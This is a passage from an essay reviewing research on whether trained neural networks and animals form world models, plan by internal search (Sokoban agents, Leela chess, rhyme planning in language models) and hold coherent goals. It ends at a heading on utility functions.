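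Adding shifts gives different results from applying Bayes' rule. Seeing the trolley raises the delivery robot's probability that the door is locked from 0.1 to 0.5, a shift of 0.4. With three independent clues of this strength, the correct probability is 0.99, but adding three shifts of 0.4 gives 1.3, which is too large to be a probability. The network's next stage of calculation turns the sums into something very close to the beliefs that ideal theory prescribes, so the network gets there by a method adapted to how it is built.

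### Beliefs in separate parts

A joint belief about several things can need many more dimensions than separate beliefs about each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional state. Every combination of their outputs had its own token, so the tokens gave no sign that there were five processes. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two each, or ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations. A joint belief would have needed 135 to reach the same threshold.

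Networks with plenty of room to represent the joint belief also kept the parts separate. When the experimenters replaced some tokens with random ones, separate beliefs were no longer fully accurate, because the noise created correlations between the parts. The networks still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was heavy, they later used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

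This bears on Wentworth's question of why trained systems so often have separable parts, which Nayebi's theorem did not answer. In these experiments, ordinary training favoured separate parts even when they made the network somewhat less accurate, at least early on. But the experiments concern how the network arranges information, and the mechanisms that process it could still be thoroughly mixed.

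In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) added the intervention that the earlier work lacked. They trained transformers on the joint output of two processes that respond to each other, and found the belief about each process in its own set of directions. They then replaced the belief about one process with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, and left the other belief unchanged. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions. The method did not steer predictions effectively for some other processes.

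The separation also depended on what the network could observe. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid the output of one of the two processes. The correct belief then no longer split into parts, and its number of dimensions rose from 8 to about 22. The number of dimensions the networks needed rose from an average of 16 to 27.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a quantity from ideal theory can become a working part of a trained system without anyone designing it in, but it comes from very small worlds. The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and nobody can calculate the correct belief state for ordinary text. The networks also only predict, so although they track a hidden state well, the experiments don't test whether they can compare the results of different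 actions.

### A street map that does not fit together

Navigation requires a model that stays consistent over many steps. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some models on the shortest routes, some on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks.

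The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the current location.

However, predicting a possible next turn is an easy test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Manhattan has a milder version of this problem because it has only about two streets per intersection, so many intersections allow the same next turns.

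The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result in computer science, suggests a better test. In a system of this kind, with redundant states merged, any two states differ in which sequences can follow them, but the difference may appear only in long sequences. For example, two rooms may both have a door to the east, while only one of them lets you go east twice. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, which they call compression. They also tested whether the networks allow different continuations after routes that end at different intersections, which they call distinction.

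The network trained on random walks always predicted a possible next turn, but scored only 50 per cent on compression, meaning that it treated about half the pairs of routes to the same intersection as though they led to different places. The maps that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from each network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Unexpected detours also made the networks' route-finding break down.

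The detour results matter more than the strange maps, because a network could navigate perfectly with a map whose errors were all in places it never used. But an agent that plans with a sound map can recover from a wrong turn, just as the delivery robot with a floor plan could work around a locked door. These networks had apparently learned many good routes without learning the structure that connects them.

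### Orbits without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network can reuse what it has learned. They simulated planets orbiting a sun, recorded the positions in sequences of 1,000 observations, and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

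They then briefly trained the network on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. A network whose predictions rested on Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples, since force is central to that theory, but this network's answers were inaccurate. An automated search for a formula that described those answers found one that bore no resemblance to Newton's law, under which force is proportional to both masses and to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems.

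The training task didn't strictly require Newton's law of gravity. Kepler predicted orbits almost perfectly from their geometry alone, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. As in the theorems about regret, training is unlikely to make a network encode information that its task doesn't require. The missing law of gravity is therefore not very damaging by itself. The change of formula is more damaging, because a network with any one compact model, including Kepler's, would presumably have extrapolated more consistently.

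Vafa and colleagues also have a general version of this test. They invent many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, train the network briefly on each, and test how it generalises to new cases. In Othello, for example, they can give every board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that generalises by board should give two games the same label if they lead to the same board, and often different labels if they don't. Both conditions are necessary, because a network that always answered 0 would satisfy the first.

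The Othello networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead. This is compatible with the interventions on Othello boards, which show that a network uses its representation of the board for the task it was trained on. The labelling test shows that the network does not draw on that representation first for a new task. Brief retraining may also pick up whatever feature is easiest to read, in which case a network could contain a good model and still do badly. A poor result is evidence against a model that the network can readily use for other purposes, but I would not treat it as proof that the model is absent.

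### Whether different networks end up alike

If capable networks acquire good models of the same world, their internal representations should become more alike. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that pictures and texts are partial observations of the same reality, and that networks converge on a representation of that reality as they grow and improve, whatever their design or training data.

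Each network arranges its activations in its own way, so two networks' activations are not directly comparable, but researchers can compare which items each network places close together. With 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, they can find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in an image network and each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The similarity score is the average proportion of neighbours that a photograph and its caption share. Unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent by chance. Huh and colleagues reported that more capable networks were more alike on a measure of this kind.

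Later work has narrowed the claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that capability is linked to similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure, and that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues showed that a network's size and the way researchers combine scores across layers can inflate the results. For example, two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 24 layers each offer 576, so the best match tends to be higher even if the networks are no more similar.

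Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure the scores that chance alone would produce. After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures of overall arrangement but remained for measures of nearest neighbours. The networks increasingly agreed on which items were close to each other, but not on how close they were. This agreement is more than Nayebi's corollary requires, since the corollary leaves the arrangement of memory entirely free, but it falls well short of a single shared representation.

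*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. If a state occurs whenever the trolley is present, and also when a similar cart is, does it represent the trolley, or "trolley or cart"? The similarity scores cannot settle this because they are built from correlations. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task, which is also what an intervention tests. Without such evidence, similarity between networks supports only the claim that they agree in the information they encode.

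### Current language models

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that "world model" now refers to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Language models learn from text full of events, actions and consequences. The next token may describe what someone did or what resulted, depending on the preceding text, so the same training can teach both a policy and a model of its effects. Zhu concludes only that this may produce implicit representations of the world.

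*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses a language model for this kind of prediction. Given a proposed change to an AI training experiment and the records of earlier attempts, the model predicts the median improvement. This comes closer than Othello to a world model in the full sense, because the model predicts the result of an action that nobody has taken yet. But accurate forecasts would show only that the language model behaves as if it had a world model, since the knowledge behind them could be either one model of how training works or a large collection of rules of thumb.

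### One model or many patches

The networks with the most unified models, such as those in the belief-state experiments, learned from small processes in which a compact state was enough for every prediction. Their training data covered almost everything that could happen, and any distinction a network dropped would eventually have reduced its accuracy.

Patches are more likely where the data cover only a narrow part of the world. Shortest routes seldom show what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random walks cover much more of the map, and Vafa and colleagues found that training on random walks produced more coherent maps. In Othello, they likewise found more coherent models in networks trained on random games than in those trained on championship games. Li and colleagues' probes also did better on networks trained on random games, with a best error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 9.4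 per cent for championship games. Quantity may explain part of that difference, since the training data included 20 million random games but only about 112,000 championship games.

Spare capacity might also encourage patches, much as a large memory lets the delivery robot use a lookup table. The Othello network has about 25 million weights, more than enough for a thousand or so board patterns. A smaller network might have to find something more general, but this is a conjecture, and the separate beliefs in Shai and colleagues' later experiments appeared even when the networks had spare capacity.

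A transformer that must answer in one pass through eight layers cannot update a board 60 times in sequence, so applying local rules in parallel may be the best method open to it. A language model that writes out its reasoning is less restricted, because it can record the position after each move and read it back. It could then follow the programmer's algorithm, with part of its world model in the text it writes instead of in its activations.

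## Search: whether capable agents plan internally

A world model predicts what an action would lead to, but the agent still has to use those predictions to choose what to do. The most direct way is search, in which the agent generates possible actions or plans, evaluates their predicted results and chooses among them. The delivery robot with a floor plan does this when it finds the door locked.

The main alternative is amortisation, in which an agent stores the results of past searches so that it can respond without searching again. The robot that plans at night and follows a table during the day has amortised its search, so it can choose a door with a single lookup. A neural network is more flexible than a table because it can also respond sensibly to situations that no search covered, as AlphaZero's network does in positions that were not in its training.

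This flexibility makes search and amortisation hard to tell apart from the outside. A network that solves a new problem in one pass may have generalised from earlier answers or searched within that pass. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. An agent can meet these conditions without a separate world model, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

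### Wentworth's case for general-purpose search

In 2022 Wentworth argued that training should tend to produce general-purpose search, meaning a process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Such a process can settle a plan one part at a time. Someone planning a trip to the shops, for example, usually finds a free hour first, then picks a shop near where they will be then, and leaves the exact route for later. He thinks many people wrongly imagine search as listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones.

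A process of this kind is retargetable, meaning one can give it a different goal without rebuilding it. This is useful even to an agent with only one goal, because search is recursive. To take a parcel to a laboratory upstairs, the delivery robot has to get to the lift and then from there to the laboratory. Each part is a route-finding problem, so a routine that accepts any start and destination can solve the parts as well as the whole.

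Search also needs heuristics to be practical, and Wentworth argues that these need not be tied to particular tasks. A searcher can generate them by relaxing a problem, that is, by temporarily ignoring some of its constraints. If the robot ignores the walls, the shortest route to any room is a straight line, so it can first explore directions that reduce the straight-line distance. This heuristic depends on the building but hardly at all on the destination. Wentworth expects most heuristics to be like this, because the same few constraints limit most of what one can do in a given environment.

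The last step relies on Wentworth's view that training tends to find broad optima. If a policy needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can vary freely, which makes its optimum broad. Wentworth argues that training therefore favours compact policies, and that when the tasks are varied enough, a few general parts are more compact than many specialised ones. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of chess openings. A program that searches through future moves could in theory arrive at the same openings as a thick book of memorised ones, and would be much shorter.

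### Vendrov's objection

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov argued in the same year that gradient descent does not select for inner search. A network usually has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and training does not strongly favour short descriptions, so a search that takes little code but millions of evaluations does badly. The argument from compactness would be strong if training instead selected the shortest program regardless of how long it takes to run.

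*Searching for Search* describes two more difficulties for transformers. First, a single pass allows only as many successive steps as there are layers, a limit the Othello network also faced. Second, the layers don't share weights, so if a search has to evaluate ten positions one after another, the network must learn ten copies of the evaluation routine in different layers. This duplication removes much of the saving that made search attractive.

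Wentworth replied that this is an objection to brute-force search, which nobody should expect to find. Vendrov counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. By that standard, human problem-solving is not very search-like, since a person may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, is not search at all, because it calculates the answer without evaluating any candidates. Wentworth thinks we judge whether a search has worked by evaluating consequences, but that the search itself need not consist mainly of such evaluation.

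Part of this disagreement is about what counts as "search". Others objected that Wentworth's definition covers every way of solving problems, including lookup tables. He replied that it excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a lookup table of routes through a building with 100 rooms handles 9,900 combinations of start and destination.

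Even if training favours compact and general procedures, the argument also doesn't show that those procedures compare plans, because that depends on how irregular the environment is. If the 100 rooms form a square grid and every door is open, the rule "go east or west to the right column, then north or south to the right room" handles all 9,900 combinations of start and destination. This rule is general, retargetable and extremely compact, but it never compares two routes. If a third of the doors are locked, the rule fails and a route-finding search becomes much more attractive.

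Vendrov's objection suggests looking first at systems that can run the same circuit repeatedly before they act, which includes brains and recurrent networks.

### Two-step choices in people and rats

Psychologists distinguish model-free choice, in which an agent repeats whatever has been followed by reward, from model-based choice, in which it works out where each action leads. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to tell them apart. A player chooses A or B. A leads to place X 70 per cent of the time and to place Y otherwise, while B does the reverse. At X or Y the player chooses again and may win some money, and the odds of winning change slowly during the session.

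Suppose a player chooses A, unexpectedly arrives at Y, and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to choose A again, while a model-based player becomes more likely to choose B, because B is the better way to get back to Y. The people Daw and colleagues tested showed a mix of both patterns. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody trained rats on a version of the task and reported in 2017 that the rats' choices were mainly model-based. Temporarily silencing part of the hippocampus made those choices less model-based.

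However, Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan had pointed out in 2015 that a simple habit can produce the same pattern. The habit is to choose B after a win at Y and A after a win at X. Writing this rule requires knowing the odds, but a rat that acquires it through long practice can follow it without predicting anything. The obvious test is to swap the odds so that A usually leads to Y. A planner that notices the swap can immediately change its choice after a win at either X or Y, while an animal with the old habit has to learn a new one.

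This objection seems more serious for rats, which practise for thousands of trials, than for people who hear the rules and then play for an hour. But even a truly model-based player has only two actions to compare. The task shows whether knowledge of consequences influences choice, but it requires hardly any search.

### Replay before a journey

The experiments that altered place cells did not settle whether animals use a map to try out routes in advance. The best candidate for a mechanism is replay. When a rat pauses, its place cells often fire in a sequence that traces a path, typically within a few tenths of a second.

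Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded these sequences in 2013 while rats alternated between searching for food in unpredictable places and returning to a fixed home location. Before a journey home, the sequences tended to trace the route the rat was about to take, even when it had not made that journey before. In 2022 John Widloski and Foster moved barriers in an arena and found that the replayed paths went round the barriers in their new positions. The planning robot does something similar when someone locks the door.

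Other experiments fit the planning explanation less well. In 2019 Alyssa Carey and colleagues gave rats a choice between an arm of a maze with food and an arm with water. Hungry rats mostly chose food and thirsty rats mostly chose water, but their replay favoured the other arm. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues had rats search eight arms for the one currently rewarded, and found that replay did not predict where the rats would go next. Replay mostly depicted places that had been rewarding earlier, which suggests that it helps to preserve memories.

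It is also unclear how much replay affects the next choice. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues showed that interrupting the bursts of activity that contain replay made rats worse at a task that depended on remembering their previous trip. This is causal evidence that the bursts matter, but interrupting them removes replayed memories along with any replayed plans. A better test would be to change the destination of a replayed path and check whether the rat goes to the new one. Marcelo Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that replay updates the animal's stored estimates of which actions are worthwhile, sometimes just before they are needed and sometimes long before. If so, much of replay is amortisation, like the planning the robot does at night.

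### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Experimenters can alter a network's plan much more precisely than a rat's. The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, for example by trapping a box in a corner.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind designed a recurrent network that played Sokoban very well without a built-in world model or search procedure. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, carrying its memory forward. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving. This suggested planning, though extra time might also help a complicated set of heuristics.

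Bush and colleagues examined a network of this design that had learned to solve puzzles with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board. The network keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square. Linear probes given only these numbers predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

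They could also watch the routes develop. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew at once. In some puzzles the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

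For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. They changed the network's activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never step here" and the first square of the long route as the next step. The agent then took the long route and solved the puzzle in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30 per cent for random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they redirected a box in the same way and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

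The plans also adapted in some unfamiliar puzzles, including ones where walls appeared or disappeared partway through, which a table of memorised solutions would not explain.

### How the network builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent parts of a plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

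To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 plan channels reduced the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, and doing it to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference.

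The network extends its plan using small sets of weights that it applies at every square. If "box right" is active at one square, these weights activate it at the next square to the right, where the push would leave the box. They therefore encode part of the rules of Sokoban. Other weights extend the plan backward from a target, or turn it when it cannot continue straight.

Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the plan channels. The same weights then spread these values backward, which erases the route's last few steps and lets an alternative route develop. If two routes lead away from a box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

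The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to extend it to a larger puzzle. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and long routes tended to fade before they were complete. After the researchers multiplied the plan-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. They also found the same main components in four other networks they had trained independently.

The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects box and target first. It doesn't appear to store the length of either route when choosing. The researchers exploited this to get the agent to take the longer of two routes. Training gave a small penalty for every step, so an idealised planner would instead add up the penalties for each route and choose the route with the lower total.

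The Sokoban results meet all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions, and the plan clearly helps produce the agent's behaviour. Nobody designed the search, but the designers provided a network that is laid out like the board and repeats the same local calculation, which makes it well suited to extending routes. This is what one would expect from Vendrov's objection. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent that was not recurrent, so this kind of repetition can't be essential.

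The search is retargetable to a limited extent, because the target squares are part of the input and the network plans towards them wherever they are. But the network has learned only how boxes and walls behave, and there is no sign that it could plan towards a different kind of goal, such as keeping all the boxes together. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

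### Look-ahead in a chess network

The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible sequences of moves. The network learns to predict which moves that search will favour, so it is designed to approximate the search's results without running it. It might do this by recognising patterns in the position or by learning to look ahead itself.

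In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the 15-layer network without its explicit search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not. Each puzzle's best line had at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. When Jenner and colleagues replaced its activations for the destination square of the follow-up move with those from a slightly different position, the network became much less likely to choose the correct first move. The average effect was equivalent to the probability of choosing that move falling from 50 to 13 per cent. For most other squares, even the largest effect in each puzzle was equivalent, on average, to a fall from 50 to about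 37 per cent.

They also found a connection that carries information from the follow-up move's destination back to the first move's destination. It is one of roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple probe identified the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

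This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found information in the network about moves up to the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves, although the information about the seventh was weak.

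The mechanism depended on the type of position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved. It mattered much less in other puzzles, and some parts of the network behaved differently when checkmate was near. However, the network seemed to process the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways. On this evidence, the network has several specialised ways of looking ahead that share some parts.

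### Chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far amortisation can go. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained transformers to predict the resulting 15 billion estimates, then had each transformer play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

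The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero with search. Very few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorisation doesn't explain the score.

But explicit search improved play considerably. In a tournament among the programs, one of Leela's networks was rated 2418 when it chose the move leading to the position it evaluated as best, and the full program was rated 2858 with 400 simulated continuations per move. On the usual rating scale, a 440-point gap means the stronger player should take about 93 per cent of the game points. The 270-million-parameter transformer was rated 2299, and the version of Stockfish it had learned from was rated 2711.

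The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training labels gave every forced checkmate the same value, so when several moves were winning, it might start on one plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw. An agent that kept its plan from one move to the next could avoid this.

This transformer does not prove that strong play needs no search. Ruoss and colleagues claim only that it does no explicit search, and Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength. It may well have learned to look ahead internally to predict Stockfish's estimates. In that case, "amortised" describes how it was trained but not necessarily how it computes a move.

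### When heuristics overrule the search

The network may not play the right move even when look-ahead finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each layer if the later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed look-ahead working much as usual in these puzzles.

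The correct line included a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. Later layers gave more weight to safety, such as protecting the king. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations against one of these safety preferences, the network solved 72 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. This supports their explanation, but perhaps less strongly than it first appears. In a separate set of puzzles, the same steering also solved about a third of those that no layer had got right, so part of the improvement may come from favouring aggressive moves in puzzles that reward them.

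Sandmann and colleagues took the failed puzzles and ran the search that generates Leela's training targets. The search gave the correct move 93 per cent of the weight on average, so the training objective was not at fault. Favouring cautious moves presumably works well in ordinary games, but the network also does it in rare positions where it is wrong. The network therefore does look ahead, but its heuristics can override the result, whereas AIXI always takes the action its search selects.

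### Rhymes in language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, so it could write rhymed verse by picking a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of each line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvisation. A model that plans would pick the rhyming word first, then write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends with "a starving rabbit". Activity corresponding to both "rabbit" and "habit" was present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The same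 kind of intervention at other positions had no effect.

Later papers found that this kind of planning is widespread but shallow. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a later word before writing it, from backward planning, in which that representation influences the words leading up to that word. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the rhyme was concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break, though it appeared at the line break only in larger models.

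*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter test that requires one representation to help cause both the planned word and the text that prepares for it. Some models pass in simple cases. For example, they write "an" because they plan to write "accountant" next, and removing the representation of "accountant" changes which article they write. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

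In an experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme changed the last word of the line, but the middle of the line evidently did little to prepare for it. When the experimenters removed the last word and asked the same model to complete the line without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because they used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed successfully.

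Claude 3.5 Haiku did adjust the middle of the line, where "starving" became "powerful". But none of these experiments shows a model comparing the lines that different rhymes would produce. Having two candidate words active at once is as compatible with simple association as with such a comparison. The models meet two of Bush and colleagues' conditions, because they form something like a plan and it influences what they write. But there is little evidence that they evaluate the plan.

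### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer, can search in the text they write by proposing an approach, finding a mistake in it and trying another. Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban agent revises plans with the self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely by rewarding correct answers. Writing also lets the search run for more successive steps than a single pass through the model allows.

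Sandmann and colleagues describe a further similarity to chess programs. The language model guides a search among possible chains of reasoning and is then trained on the successful ones. Search and amortisation alternate, as they do in AlphaZero.

This is the most general search that any trained network has shown, since a user can set almost any goal by typing it. But it is weaker evidence of convergence than its generality suggests, because a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text in which people work through problems, compare options and change their minds before it learns to reason through reinforcement learning. The Sokoban agent had no such examples, so it is the better case of a system arriving at search independently.

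The written search also may not determine the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the text. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic shortened models' written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Those models had not had today's training in reasoning, so the results may differ for current models, but the same test can be used on them.

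### Several algorithms with one function

The systems that do plan use different algorithms. The Sokoban network builds many pieces of a route at once, from both ends. Leela's network passes information between the squares involved in a few promising lines of play. Replay in rats traces one path at a time, and a reasoning model writes out its attempts in words. Each system represents something that has not happened yet before the agent acts, and at least in the networks, this representation affects what the agent does. The systems share this function with idealised theory, but none of them uses AIXI's exhaustive lookahead.

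These systems also differ in how general their search is. Leela's look-ahead varies with the type of position even within one game, while the Sokoban network uses much the same mechanism for any arrangement of walls and targets. Only people and reasoning models can clearly take on goals from many unrelated fields. We would expect this pattern from Wentworth's argument if varied training is what makes general search worthwhile, but the networks differ in so many other ways that comparing them hardly tests the argument.

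### Why no theorem yet requires search

The world-model theorems show that an agent with certain abilities must encode certain information. No comparable theorem shows that it must search. A theorem about behaviour alone could not show this, because a large enough lookup table can reproduce any policy that search produces. Optimal performance in the limit does not always require a separate search either, as Self-AIXI shows.

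A theorem would therefore have to assume limits on the agent's memory and time. An open 8 × 8 Sokoban board with four boxes and four targets has about 24 trillion arrangements of boxes, targets and player, and varying the walls would add more. No practical agent could store a move for each. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means a fast method for solving levels of any size would provide a fast method for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Almost no computer scientist believes such a method exists.

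These facts rule out tables and quick universal formulas, but they don't establish that an agent must generate and compare plans. Like the lower bound for sorting, they set a minimum amount of work for any method and leave the choice of method open. They also concern levels of every size, while an agent may only meet levels that a good set of heuristics can solve.

Wentworth set out to prove that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world very likely searches over an internal model. That is the kind of result that could show that capable agents plan internally. To rule out tables and simple rules, its premises would have to include tasks too varied for a table to cover and an environment too irregular for a rule like "right column, then right room". The agent would also need enough time to compare plans before it acts, because otherwise the best program for its machine might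 still be a table or a rule.

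## Goals: what coherence theorems imply and what measured preferences show

An agent that compares plans needs a way to rank their predicted results. AIXI ranks them by the reward it expects to receive from outside. Most other idealised theories use a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. They say the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of these numbers. People often cite coherence theorems to explain why any sufficiently good agent would choose this way.

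### From preferences to a utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the basic result in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Their four axioms apply to any lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
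- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another mixture of them is worse than Y.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

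Suppose the delivery robot can bring a parcel on time, bring it late or lose it. We can give "on time" a utility of 1 and "lost" a utility of 0. If the robot is indifferent between a late parcel and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of "on time" and a 40 per cent chance of "lost", then "late" has a utility of 0.6. If the robot takes the corridor, the parcel arrives on time on 80 per cent of mornings and late on the rest. If it takes the door, the parcel arrives on time on 90 per cent of mornings and is lost on the rest. The corridor's expected utility is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 and the door's is 0.9, so a robot that obeys the axioms must prefer the corridor.

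Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped this assumption. His agent chooses between acts whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world, and his axioms yield both a utility function and a probability for every event. Nayebi finds an event's probability by having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds.

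### The money pump

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent who violates them will waste things it cares about. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. It starts with A and pays a trader 1 to swap A for C. It then pays another 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A. The agent now has A again and is 3 poorer.

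This pump works only if the agent doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can work out that accepting B will lead it to accept A and finish 3 poorer. It prefers to stop at C, having paid 1, so it makes the first trade and refuses the second. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book describes more elaborate pumps, meant to work even on agents that know every offer in advance.

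### Why a utility function is only an as-if description

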